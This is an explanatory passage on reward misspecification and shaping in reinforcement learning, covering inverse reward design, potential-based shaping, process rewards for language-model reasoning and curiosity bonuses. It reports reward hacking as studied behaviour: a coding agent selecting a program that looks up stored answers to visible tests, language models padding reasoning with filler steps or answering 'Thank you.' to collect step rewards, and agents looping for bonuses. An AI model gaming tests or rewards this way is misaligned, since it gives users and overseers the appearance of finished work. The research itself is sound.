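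A low score on the hidden tests doesn't prove that optimizing for the visible tests did any damage. The agent may be unable to write a better program, and weaker models did have larger gaps between the two scores. The C compiler task provides clearer evidence. A search using the agent Codex first produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search then selected a program that looked up stored answers to the visible tests. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

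Zhao and colleagues then added visible tests that combine features and kept the hidden tests the same. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on the database task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler task, and barely changed on several others. They suggest that extra tests help when the agent can do the work but lacked the signal. The gap on the database task could also have shrunk partly because the added tests are harder, which lowers the visible score.

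The number of tests needed for full coverage grows quickly with the number of features. Ten features have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and each combination may need its own test. Adding tests also doesn't help if none of them checks the part that fails. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests put the tested behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library the user had requested unused or missing.

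### Charging for displacement

A city that can't afford sensors on every street could instead count the cars leaving the highway and penalize the traffic system for each one. Suppose the harmful plan above diverts 15,000 cars, and each adds two hours of delay on the streets, including delay to other drivers. With a penalty of two hours per car, the plan's total is 10 + 30 = 40 thousand hours, worse than the present 30 thousand, so the system rejects it. With a penalty of one hour, the total is 25 thousand, and the system adopts the plan.

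If the charge is too high, the system rejects good plans. Suppose another plan diverts 5,000 cars, which lowers highway delay to 18 and raises street delay to 20, for a total of 38. With a charge of two hours per car, highway delay plus the charge is 28, so the system accepts the plan. At three hours per car the sum is 33, and the system rejects the plan even though it would reduce total delay. The city therefore needs a decent estimate of the harm in the places it doesn't measure, perhaps from occasional surveys.

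*Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law* mentions a more general remedy of this kind, called an impact measure. It adds a term to the reward that stands in for preferences the designer left out.

### Reading the proxy as evidence

A designer can penalize displacement only if they know what the proxy leaves out. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the designer, Alice, forgets about lava. She writes a reward for a robot that she expects to cross dirt and grass, and the robot later meets lava. Her proxy assigns lava a value that she never chose, and relying on that value risks an extremal Goodhart failure.

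Their method treats the proxy as evidence about the true reward. It assumes that a designer is more likely to write a proxy if it leads to good behaviour, by the true reward, in the environment she had in mind. The inference has three steps:

1. Find the behaviour that the proxy produces in the design environment, and add up its features to get a list of totals, φ.
2. For each candidate set of true weights w, calculate how likely the designer would be to write this proxy: P(proxy | w) = e^(β w·φ) / Z(w). A larger β means a more reliable designer. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every proxy she could have written.
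3. Multiply by the prior probability of w and rescale, which gives the probability of w given the proxy.

Suppose the robot can reach its target in the design environment by four steps on dirt or three on grass. Alice's proxy gives −1 per step on dirt, −2 on grass and 0 on lava, so the robot takes the dirt route, which totals −4 against −6 for grass. Suppose also that β is 1 and that half the proxies Alice could have written lead to each route. If the true weight on grass is −2, the probability that she writes a proxy leading to the dirt route is e^−4 / (e^−4 + e^−6), or 0.88. If the true weight is −1, the grass route is better, and the probability is only 0.27. Her proxy is therefore about 3.3 times as likely if the true weight is −2 as it is if the true weight is −1.

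Neither route crosses lava, so every lava weight explains the proxy equally well, and the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

A robot with those beliefs can still choose to cross lava if it maximizes expected reward. Suppose it considers lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 equally likely. On a new map, the short route crosses two squares of lava and the long one takes six steps on dirt. The average lava weight is 0, so the lava route has an expected reward of 0 and the dirt route −6, and the robot takes the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst plausible weights. The lava route then scores −20, so the robot takes the dirt.

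### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a grid world called Lavaland. The design map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test map was lava. Robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that optimized the proxy reward as written.

In another test, two sensors gave the same reading for every square on the design map but different readings for some new squares, which one sensor identified as the target and the other as grass. The cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors identified as one.

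These versions gave the robot a feature for each type of terrain. In a harder version, the robot had only 50 raw measurements per square and no feature for lava. The method still helped when the designer fitted the proxy directly to the measurements. All the robots did worse when the proxy relied on a classifier whose only categories were dirt, grass and target, because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as a target.

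The outcome measure was the share of runs that touched lava. This captures the benefit of caution but not its drawbacks, so a robot that never moves would get a perfect score.

The worst-case rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to every feature can change which behaviour the rule selects. The same shift doesn't affect a robot that maximizes expected reward. If the start state is the reference, a very uncertain robot tends to stay put. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results by using the average features from the design environment, which makes the robot try to repeat familiar behaviour. They attribute these results to the similarity between the design and test maps, so they may not hold for other tasks.

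The method also fails if the candidates include neither the true reward nor one close to it. It assumes that designers' mistakes follow a simple pattern, but real designers may make the same mistake repeatedly.

### What later work changed

Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, had designers write a separate proxy for each environment, then combined the proxies by the same kind of inference. In their experiments, participants saw the desired behaviour and wrote rewards to produce it. Writing separate proxies took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. On new environments, the shortfall from the best possible true reward was 69.8% smaller. These gains come from making it easier for a designer to cover more situations, not from caution, since Ratner and colleagues planned for the average reward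 rather than the worst case.

Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, extended inverse reward design by asking the designer questions. In their example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her shopping assistant correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice that her reward ignores overnight flights. The original method learns only that the $7 flight was best. Asking Alice to choose between a reward that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight reveals the missing preference. In simulations, asking designers to choose from small sets of options outperformed the original method after as few as five questions, although the designers were simulated too. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) extends this approach but leaves out questions about individual weights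 because of performance problems.

All of Mindermann and colleagues' questions concern one design environment, so they can't reveal anything about lava if that environment contains none. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method in which the robot searches a large collection of environments and shows the designer those that would reveal most about the true reward, which tend to be cases where the current proxy fails. In a simplified driving task, this improved the car's behaviour on held-out environments more quickly. Someone still has to think of including lava in the collection. Unexpected failures remain possible, as He and Dragan concede, if the real world differs drastically from it.

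### The price of caution

A robot that avoids unfamiliar terrain also misses any benefits there. If the two unknown squares in the example were worth 10 each, the cautious robot would get −6 instead of 20. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest using the robot's uncertainty to decide when to ask the designer.

*Correlated Proxies* makes a policy cautious without listing candidate rewards, by penalizing states and actions that are rare under a trusted base policy. For example, if the base policy imitates human drivers, the penalty applies to stopping indefinitely on a ramp.

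This penalty prevents some of the possible improvement, meaning the difference in true reward between the base policy and a policy trained directly on the true reward. The amount lost varies widely. The best version of the penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement in the traffic simulator and 86% in the glucose simulator, where health was the true reward this time, but only 21% in the COVID simulator. Without any penalty, all three policies ended up with far lower true reward than the base policy. The percentages are somewhat optimistic because the penalty strength was chosen to maximize true reward, which a real designer couldn't observe.

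*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) instead gives less weight to rewards that both the model and people are uncertain about. This can help with lava if the uncertainty is detected. It wouldn't help the city if its software recorded zero delay for every street without a sensor, because those zeros would look as certain as any other reading.

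## Shaping rewards and positive reward cycles

Designers can also add shaping rewards to a proxy, which are meant to help the agent learn rather than to describe the goal. An agent rewarded only for finishing a task may never finish it by chance, and then it has nothing to learn from. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, compares the problem to teaching a dog to fetch slippers. A dog that gets a treat only for delivering them may never get one, so the trainer first rewards it for going into the closet, then for approaching the slippers, then for picking them up.

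The trainer stops rewarding the dog for going to the closet once it does so readily. But a reward formula usually stays the same throughout training, so an agent can keep collecting the reward for an early stage and never move to the next one.

### The bicycle, the soccer robot and the boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, according to a passage that Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It collected rewards on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest. (Parr's lecture blames a bonus for balancing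 instead, which doesn't match the quoted passage.)

In a similar example, the designer of a soccer robot wants it to score goals but adds a reward for touching the ball. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how such an agent might repeatedly touch and release the ball instead of trying to win, and Parr describes it as vibrating against the ball. Neither source gives measurements, so the example is better as an illustration than as evidence.

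*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) is OpenAI's first-hand account of training an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20% higher than human players.

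The researchers used the game's score as the whole reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. They didn't add the points for targets, but the targets do resemble guidance, since the game's designers laid them out along the route.

### One step forward and one step back

All three agents found a positive reward cycle, a loop that earns a net reward each time without any progress on the goal. In a small example from Klassen's slides, a bicycle moves along a row of positions with the goal at the end. Each ordinary step gives a reward of −1, the step into the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for every ordinary step towards the goal.

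| Extra reward | Step forward | Step back | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3 for each step forward | 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 for each step forward, −3 for each step back | 2 | −4 | −2 |

If the bicycle starts four steps from the goal, riding straight there now earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Going forward and back 107 times earns 107, which is more than reaching the goal. With no limit on the number of steps, there is no best policy, because one more loop always adds reward. A larger reward for the goal would only increase the number of loops needed to exceed it.

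Discounting can hide the problem. With a discount factor of 0.99, looping forever is worth about 51 and riding straight to the goal is worth about 103, so the agent has no reason to loop. Looping becomes more valuable once the discount factor exceeds about 0.995. A designer who raises the discount factor to give later rewards more weight could therefore cause a previously harmless bonus to encourage looping.

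Subtracting 3 from the reward for each step back removes the problem for loops of any length. The two-step loop then has a total reward of −2, the same as before the designer added the shaping reward.

### The potential-based theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalized this repair. Give every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which can be any function of the state. In the example, the potentials of the four positions before the goal are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Then pay the agent the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves:

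F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever Φ is. The proof, which Klassen sets out in full, uses the optimal value Q*(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. This value satisfies the Bellman equation, in which E is the average over possible next states s′:

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′)]

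Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The part taken away can go inside the maximum, because it doesn't depend on the next action a′:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The two middle terms are F. If we write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + F(s, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′)]

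This is the Bellman equation for the problem with the shaping reward, so Q̂ is the optimal value function of that problem. It differs from Q* only by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in state s, so the shaping reward doesn't change which action is best in each state.

Adding up the shaping rewards along a single run shows why a loop can't help. Over three steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

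Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). Over T steps the total is γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the first term vanishes, every run from s₀ gets −Φ(s₀), whatever route it takes. Each policy's value then changes by the same constant, so the differences between policies don't change, and a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against a looser version of this result, that a cycle never generates shaping reward. If γ is 0.99, an agent that stands still in a state with a potential of −1 receives a shaping reward of −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 at every step. If it stands there forever, the discounted sum of these rewards is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, the same total it would get by going from that state to a goal with zero potential.

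### The converse and the conditions

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an added reward can't be written in the potential-based form, then for some choice of transitions and base reward, adding it makes a suboptimal policy look optimal. The added reward may still be harmless for other choices.

A bonus of 1 for each step forward is not potential-based. In the bicycle example it is harmless, because a loop still totals −1. If ordinary steps carry no penalty, the same loop totals +1, and the agent can circle forever. A designer therefore needs the potential-based form only to guarantee that a bonus is harmless without knowing anything about the environment.

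Giving each bonus only once is a common compromise. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate but can still change which route the agent prefers. If the extra steps in a detour to a milestone reduce the total reward by 4 and the bonus adds 5, the agent takes the detour even when the milestone is useless.

The theorem holds only if the leftover term at the end of a run, γ^T Φ(s_T), vanishes or is the same for every policy. If a run never ends, discounting shrinks the term to zero as long as the potential is bounded. If a run can end, the standard rule is to set the potential to zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential added by the previous step, but no step comes after the last one to subtract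 the potential it added.

For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 chooses between two exits. The left exit has a true reward of 1 and a potential of 5, and the right exit has a true reward of 2 and a potential of 0. Ignoring the starting potential, which is the same for both choices, the left exit scores 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 and the right exit scores 2, so the agent picks the left exit even though its true reward is lower. Setting both potentials to zero restores the scores to 1 and 2.

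Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state from which no further reward comes. And the γ in the shaping reward has to be the one in the agent's objective, a condition that engineers sometimes break on purpose. Jeon, Heim and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a simulated humanoid robot to run with a discount factor of 0.99 but left the discount out of the shaping reward, because including it made learning unstable. A little algebra gives the size of the departure:

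Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is safe, which leaves a direct reward of 1% of the potential at each step. The potentials rewarded an upright body, a certain height and symmetrical legs, so a small extra preference for these probably did little harm. The benefit was shaping rewards that were much less sensitive to scaling than ordinary ones and so easier to tune, although learning was only marginally faster.

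### Shaping as a first guess

In Q-learning, the agent keeps a table with an estimated value for each action in each state, and corrects one entry after every step. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent that receives potential-based shaping rewards makes the same corrections, given the same experience, as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s.

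Suppose a step has a reward of −1 and leads from a state with potential 4 to one with potential 6, with γ = 0.9. The shaped agent starts with estimates of 0 for both states, so its error is −1 + (0.9 × 6 − 4) = 0.4. The unshaped agent starts with estimates of 4 and 6, and its error is (−1 + 0.9 × 6) − 4, which is also 0.4. If each agent corrects half of its error, the shaped agent's estimate for the first state rises from 0 to 0.2 and the unshaped agent's rises from 4 to 4.2.

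The two tables always differ by the potential, which is the same for all actions in a state. Most methods for choosing actions use only the differences between a state's entries, so both agents behave the same way. Potential-based shaping is therefore equivalent to starting with a guess about how good each state is, which experience can correct. The ideal guess is Φ(s) = V*(s), the highest value the agent can achieve from s. The shaped problem's optimal values are then all zero, and the agent has almost nothing left to learn.

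Wiewiora cites earlier results on tasks where the agent has to find a goal. If the initial estimates are too low, the time the agent takes to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, optimistic estimates reduce this to polynomial growth.

### Base errors and behaviour during training

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping preserves the base reward's optimal policies, even if those policies are bad. Under the lawn robot's faulty proxy, for example, leaving for the shed at once scores 13.5 and always mowing scores 10. Adding potential-based shaping with a potential of 5 on the lawn lowers both scores by 5, so leaving still scores higher. Shaping would not have fixed the CoastRunners boat's behavior either, because circling the lagoon scored more than finishing the race under the base reward. The researchers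 needed a different base reward, such as one for finishing the race, and could then have used progress along the course as a potential.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about behaviour during training. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested this on a 9 × 9 grid crossed by a line of lava with a single gap. Stepping into lava ends the run with no reward. The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start, and they measured distance either in a straight line or along the shortest open path.

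Because lava is a terminal state, its potential has to be zero, the same as the goal's. Stepping into it from a state with a potential of −0.5 earns a shaping reward of +0.5. With the straight-line potential, the best step towards the goal from halfway there earns only about +0.12. Stepping into lava is never optimal, since every run that ends in lava or at the goal gets the same total from shaping and only the goal earns the true reward. But an untrained agent hasn't learned that, and the straight-line potential more than doubled deaths in lava early in training. In simulation this wastes only a little time, but a similar mistake could destroy a real robot.

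The shortest-path potential made learning faster, while the straight-line potential was no better than no shaping. Each condition had only ten runs, and some of the differences were barely significant. In a similar maze with a wall in place of the lava, some agents with the shortest-path potential and a small field of view got stuck in loops and never learned the task, although looping wasn't optimal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the small positive rewards for standing still were the cause, but shifting the potential to turn these rewards into penalties didn't solve the problem.

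They also trained 20 agents with a bonus for progress and no penalty for retreating, as in the first bicycle experiments, and none learned the task. Over any closed loop, the rises in potential equal the falls, so an agent earns a bonus equal to half the total movement in potential each time it goes round.

### Whether shaping errors are a fourth kind

A harmful shaping reward fits all three of the existing categories. It adds a quantity that isn't part of the goal, like the superfluous shooting penalty in Riverraid, which Pan and colleagues call an ontological error. It also behaves like a misweighting. "Steps towards the goal" can be treated as a feature with a true weight of 0, which the bicycle's designer weighted at 3. At weights below 2, a loop loses reward and the bonus is harmless.

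The scope interpretation may be the most useful because it suggests how to fix the reward. The bonus equals the change in potential multiplied by an indicator that is 1 for steps forward and 0 for steps back. It is the right shaping reward, but it covers only steps forward, like a traffic proxy that has sensors only on the highways. Penalizing steps back by the potential they lose would cover the rest.

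I don't think shaping errors are a fourth way in which two reward functions can differ. They still deserve separate treatment as a source of error, because a designer can check for them without knowing the true reward. The designer only has to check whether the shaping reward is a difference of potentials with the right discount and the right value at the end. This check covers only fixed potentials, so it doesn't apply to, for example, a novelty bonus that shrinks as the agent learns.

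Potential-based shaping also shows that a proxy can differ from the true reward at almost every step without containing any error. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the bicycle's rewards for ordinary steps are 2 and −4 instead of −1, but the ranking of policies that reach the goal doesn't change. Comparing two reward functions step by step can therefore greatly exaggerate how much they disagree. For the same reason, an agent's behaviour alone isn't enough to tell which of the two it was trained on.

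### Rewarding each step of a language model's reasoning

Developers who train language models on mathematics also face the sparse-reward problem, because a correct final answer gives little information about which steps were useful. One solution is a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, added these scores to the reward for a correct answer and got a less accurate model than with the correctness reward alone. The model had learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, some of them a single word or an emoji. Filler steps in their example score 0.12 to 0.20 each, but because the scores are positive, the model can keep raising its total by adding more steps, and one response reached a total of about 146.

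Like the bicycle's loop, this earns a positive net reward per step without progress, but it isn't literally a cycle. The state is the question plus everything written so far, so the model never returns to an earlier state. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often collect step rewards by repeating early steps that are known to earn partial credit. Its remedy is to have the scoring model flag circular reasoning and to deduct 0.3 if the response also fails to reach the correct answer. This remedy works only for repetition that the scoring model recognizes.

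Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing the step scores causes the problem. Training on the sums collapsed at training step 25, and by training step 80 the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. The model had learned to write the steps that score well, which set out how to approach a problem, and to leave out the solution. Cheng and colleagues propose valuing a response by its lowest-scoring step instead. An alternative is to reward differences in potential. The made-up scores below show how each rule treats the same responses. The potential starts at zero and then equals the latest step's score.

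| Response | Step scores | Sum | Worst step | Potential difference, ending at the last score | Potential difference, ending at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A solution | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| The same solution plus 20 filler steps | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, then 0.2 each | 6.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| "Thank you." | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |

Only the sum rewards the filler, but a single meaningless step with a high score still scores higher than the real solution under both the worst-step rule and the difference that ends at the last score. Cheng and colleagues observed this with the worst-step rule. The model trained stably for over 200 training steps, but at about step 270 it started to give replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. The process reward model scores each reasoning step without access to later ones, so it rated these replies highly.

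Cheng and colleagues reduced the problem by also rewarding correct answers on a tenth of the questions. They report that this raised the best benchmark average from 49.3 to 53.3, but nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23. The average on the other four rose only from 45.4 to 46.0. The stability of the combined training is a better reason to use it than the scores are.

Gao and colleagues had already tried a reward close to a potential difference. Their Delta method rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps, so repetition can't build up a large total. Their Clip method subtracts a threshold from every score and caps the result at zero, so no step can earn a positive reward. Combined with the reward for correct answers, both methods made training more stable. Gao and colleagues aimed to put an upper limit on the total reward, which is a weaker property than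 leaving the optimal policy unchanged.

Some later work claims the stronger property, which depends on the terminal condition. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) cites the theorem and defines step rewards as differences of potential. These rewards add up to the bonus that a scoring model gives the finished response, so the potential at the end isn't zero. On its own, that sum can change the optimal policy. Suppose one style of reasoning is correct 80% of the time and gets an average bonus of 0.5, while another is correct 60% of the time and gets 0.9. With 1 point for a correct answer, the average totals are 1.3 and 1.5, so training would favor the less accurate style. Setting the final potential to zero would remove this preference. But the shaping rewards would then add up to zero for every response, so they could help only a training method that uses the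 rewards of individual steps.

*SHAPE* (2026) also builds on potential-based shaping, but to save tokens it adjusts the discount to the length of each reasoning segment. The basic theorem assumes one fixed discount, so it doesn't automatically cover this method.

*Tev* (2026), which concerns long tasks for AI agents, deliberately gives up the guarantee. Its potential measures progress on the task and equals 1 exactly when the final check passes, and the agent keeps credit for partial progress. Any run that passes therefore outscores any run that fails. But a policy produces a range of runs, and training favors the policy with the highest average score, which can be one that never completes the task. For example, a policy that always reaches 0.9 without passing averages 0.9, while one that passes half the time and otherwise ends at 0.2 averages 0.6. Partial credit may still be worth this risk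 on tasks so hard that no run passes at first, since rewarding only runs that pass would then give the agent nothing to learn from.

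## Curiosity bonuses and other auxiliary rewards

To write a shaping potential, a designer needs some idea of which states are closer to the goal. A designer who lacks this knowledge can reward the agent for exploring and hope that it finds the goal. Researchers call such a bonus an intrinsic reward, because it comes from the agent's own learning rather than from the task. There are four common kinds, each with a weight α that sets its size.

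| Bonus | Formula | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | α / n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits to state s | Going to rarely visited states |
| Prediction error | α × (predicted next state − actual next state)² | Outcomes the agent can't yet predict |
| Random network distillation (RND) | α × (g(s) − f(s))², where f is a fixed random network and g is a network trained to imitate it | Observations unlike earlier ones |
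| Entropy | −α × log(probability of the chosen action) | Varying one's actions |

Random network distillation (RND) trains a network g to imitate f, a fixed network with random weights. The outputs of f are meaningless in themselves, but g matches them well on familiar observations and badly on new ones, so the gap between their outputs measures novelty.

### The noise trap

Prediction error normally shrinks as the agent learns, but it can't shrink to zero if the outcome is random. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 with equal odds at every step. The best prediction is 0.5, which has a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. With a discount factor of 0.99, watching forever is worth 25α. A goal with a reward of 1 that is 20 steps away is worth about 0.82, so the agent prefers the screen if α is above about 0.033.

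Burda, Edwards and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by placing a noisy TV in a simulated maze. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes the agent as becoming "addicted" to the random images. It also mentions a programmer who ran into the problem while training an agent to play Pokémon, where the bushes on the screen are noisy.

RND is less susceptible, because f always gives the same output for the same image and g can learn it. RND has a related problem in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which points are very rare. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang et al., 2025) reports that agents trained with RND tend to seek out danger there, a behavior known as "dancing with skulls". Dangerous situations presumably stay novel because the agent seldom survives them for long.

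### Why the 1999 theorem doesn't cover these bonuses

The theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell protects shaping rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ depends only on the state of the environment. Under such a reward, moving from s to s′ always earns the same amount. The four bonuses break this condition in three ways:

- **History.** With a visit-count bonus, entering a room earns α the first time and α/2 the second time. No single Φ can produce both numbers.
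- **The learner.** Prediction error and RND depend on the current weights of a network, which change throughout training. The agent can repeat an episode exactly and earn a different bonus.
- **The action.** Two actions that lead to the same next state have the same difference of potentials, but the entropy bonus is larger for the less likely one.

The entropy bonus also directly changes which policy is best. If two actions are worth 1 and 0 and α is 1, the policy with the highest total of reward and entropy bonus picks the better action only 73% of the time.

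An obvious response is to treat the agent's whole history as the state. A history never repeats, so a potential can then reproduce any bonus. Start with a potential of 0 and, after each step, set

new potential = (old potential + bonus) / γ

For a bonus of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the potentials are 0, 1.11, 2.35 and 3.72. The difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) is 1 at every step, as required. But the theorem also requires the leftover term at the end, γ^T Φ(s_T), to vanish or be the same for every policy. After three steps it is 0.729 × 3.72 = 2.71, which equals the discounted total of the three bonuses. The potential grows fast enough to offset the discounting, so the whole incentive remains in the leftover term.

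### Potentials that change over time

Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that a potential can keep changing during training without altering the optimal policy. The shaping reward becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. The intermediate potentials still cancel, provided the usual condition on the final potential holds.

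When the agent leaves a state, the potential subtracted should be the state's potential when the agent arrived. Suppose a state's potential is its novelty, which is 5 when the agent arrives and 2 when it leaves. Without discounting, the agent should gain 5 on arrival and lose 5 on departure. A program that looks up the latest value would subtract only 2, so the agent would gain 3 overall. Because visits reduce novelty, this mistake would systematically reward them.

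Devlin and Kudenko demonstrated the guarantee in one single-agent and one multi-agent task, using random potentials that never converged. This contradicted a published opinion that the potential must converge before the agent can. Because the potentials were random, the experiments could test whether shaping is safe but not whether it helps.

As a result, Wiewiora's equivalence no longer holds, because a starting guess can't include later changes to the potential. The guarantee is also weaker with several agents. Shaping preserves the Nash equilibria (the combinations of policies in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy), but it can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

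*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving a potential throughout training, with the potential set to zero in terminal states. But the result covers only rewards that are already differences of potentials, so a designer who wants to use an ordinary novelty bonus needs another method.

### Advice that fades

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to write a potential. For a robot whose goal is in the bottom right corner, the advice might be a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 that the agent learn a potential whose differences come to match such advice.

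*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) identified a flaw in this method. The learned potential depends on the action as well as the state, so it shifts the estimated values of different actions by different amounts. The agent therefore has to add the potential back before choosing an action. The 2015 method added back the initial potential, which was zero, instead of the current one.

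In a 2 × 2 grid with an adviser who rewarded moves away from the goal, the original method failed to learn the optimal policy, even with more exploration, while the corrected method learned it. But when the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice.

Behboudian and colleagues instead proposed policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which doesn't touch the reward. The agent learns one set of values from the true reward and another from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

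true value + ξ × advice value

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. Suppose action A has a true value of 1 and an advice value of 0, while action B has 0.8 and 0.5. The agent initially prefers B, 1.3 to 1, and switches to A once ξ is below 0.4, which happens in episode 32 if C = 50.

The guarantee requires enough training after ξ reaches zero for the agent to correct any errors from the advice. In the 2 × 2 grid, averaged over 50 runs, PIES reached the optimal policy despite bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than an unadvised agent in that grid, a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task. But Behboudian and colleagues chose the best C for each case, which was 5 for the bad advice in the small grid and 50 for the good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good can't tune C this way in advance.

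### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), which Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues proposed, keeps the bonus but cancels it at the end of the episode. The agent receives the usual bonus F at every step except the last. If the episode has N steps, numbered from 0, the last step's bonus is

−(F₀/γ^(N−1) + F₁/γ^(N−2) + … + F_(N−2)/γ)

In the earlier example, with γ = 0.9 and a bonus of 1 in each of three steps, the agent receives a penalty of 3.72 in the fourth step. The penalty is worth 2.71 when discounted to the start, which equals the discounted total of the three bonuses. This is the standard rule of setting the final potential to zero, applied to the potential over histories.

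The method requires episodes that end and a bonus that doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. Bonuses based on visit counts, prediction error or RND meet the second condition, but a bonus for "empowerment" doesn't, because it measures how much the agent's future actions can affect its future states.

A run of positive bonuses followed by a large deduction can also teach the agent to avoid the end of an episode, which is unhelpful if the goal is there. A normalized version therefore subtracts the average bonus from each step's bonus.

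Generalized reward matching (GRM) lets the designer choose when repayment happens. The designer can split a repayment over several steps, as long as the agent repays each bonus in full and never before receiving it. In the simplest version, the agent repays each bonus D steps later, or at the end of the episode if that comes first:

F′(t) = F(t) − F(t − D)/γ^D

With D = 0, the bonus disappears immediately. With a very large D, GRM is the same as PBIM. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers exactly the shaping rewards that preserve the optimum because they are differences of potentials, including potentials that depend on history.

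They tested both methods in a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal worth 1. The bonus was α/n(s), and the visit count n(s) was reset in each episode. By their simplified calculation, waiting one step reduces the discounted value of the goal by 1 − γ and adds a bonus of α/(n + 1), where n is the number of visits so far. Waiting is worthwhile on each of the first three visits to a square when α = 0.025 and γ = 0.995, but never when α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal after training.

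| Reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | Never learned the task |
| Ordinary bonus | 37.3 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end (PBIM), normalized | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| Repaid at the end (PBIM), not normalized | 37.1 | Never learned the task |
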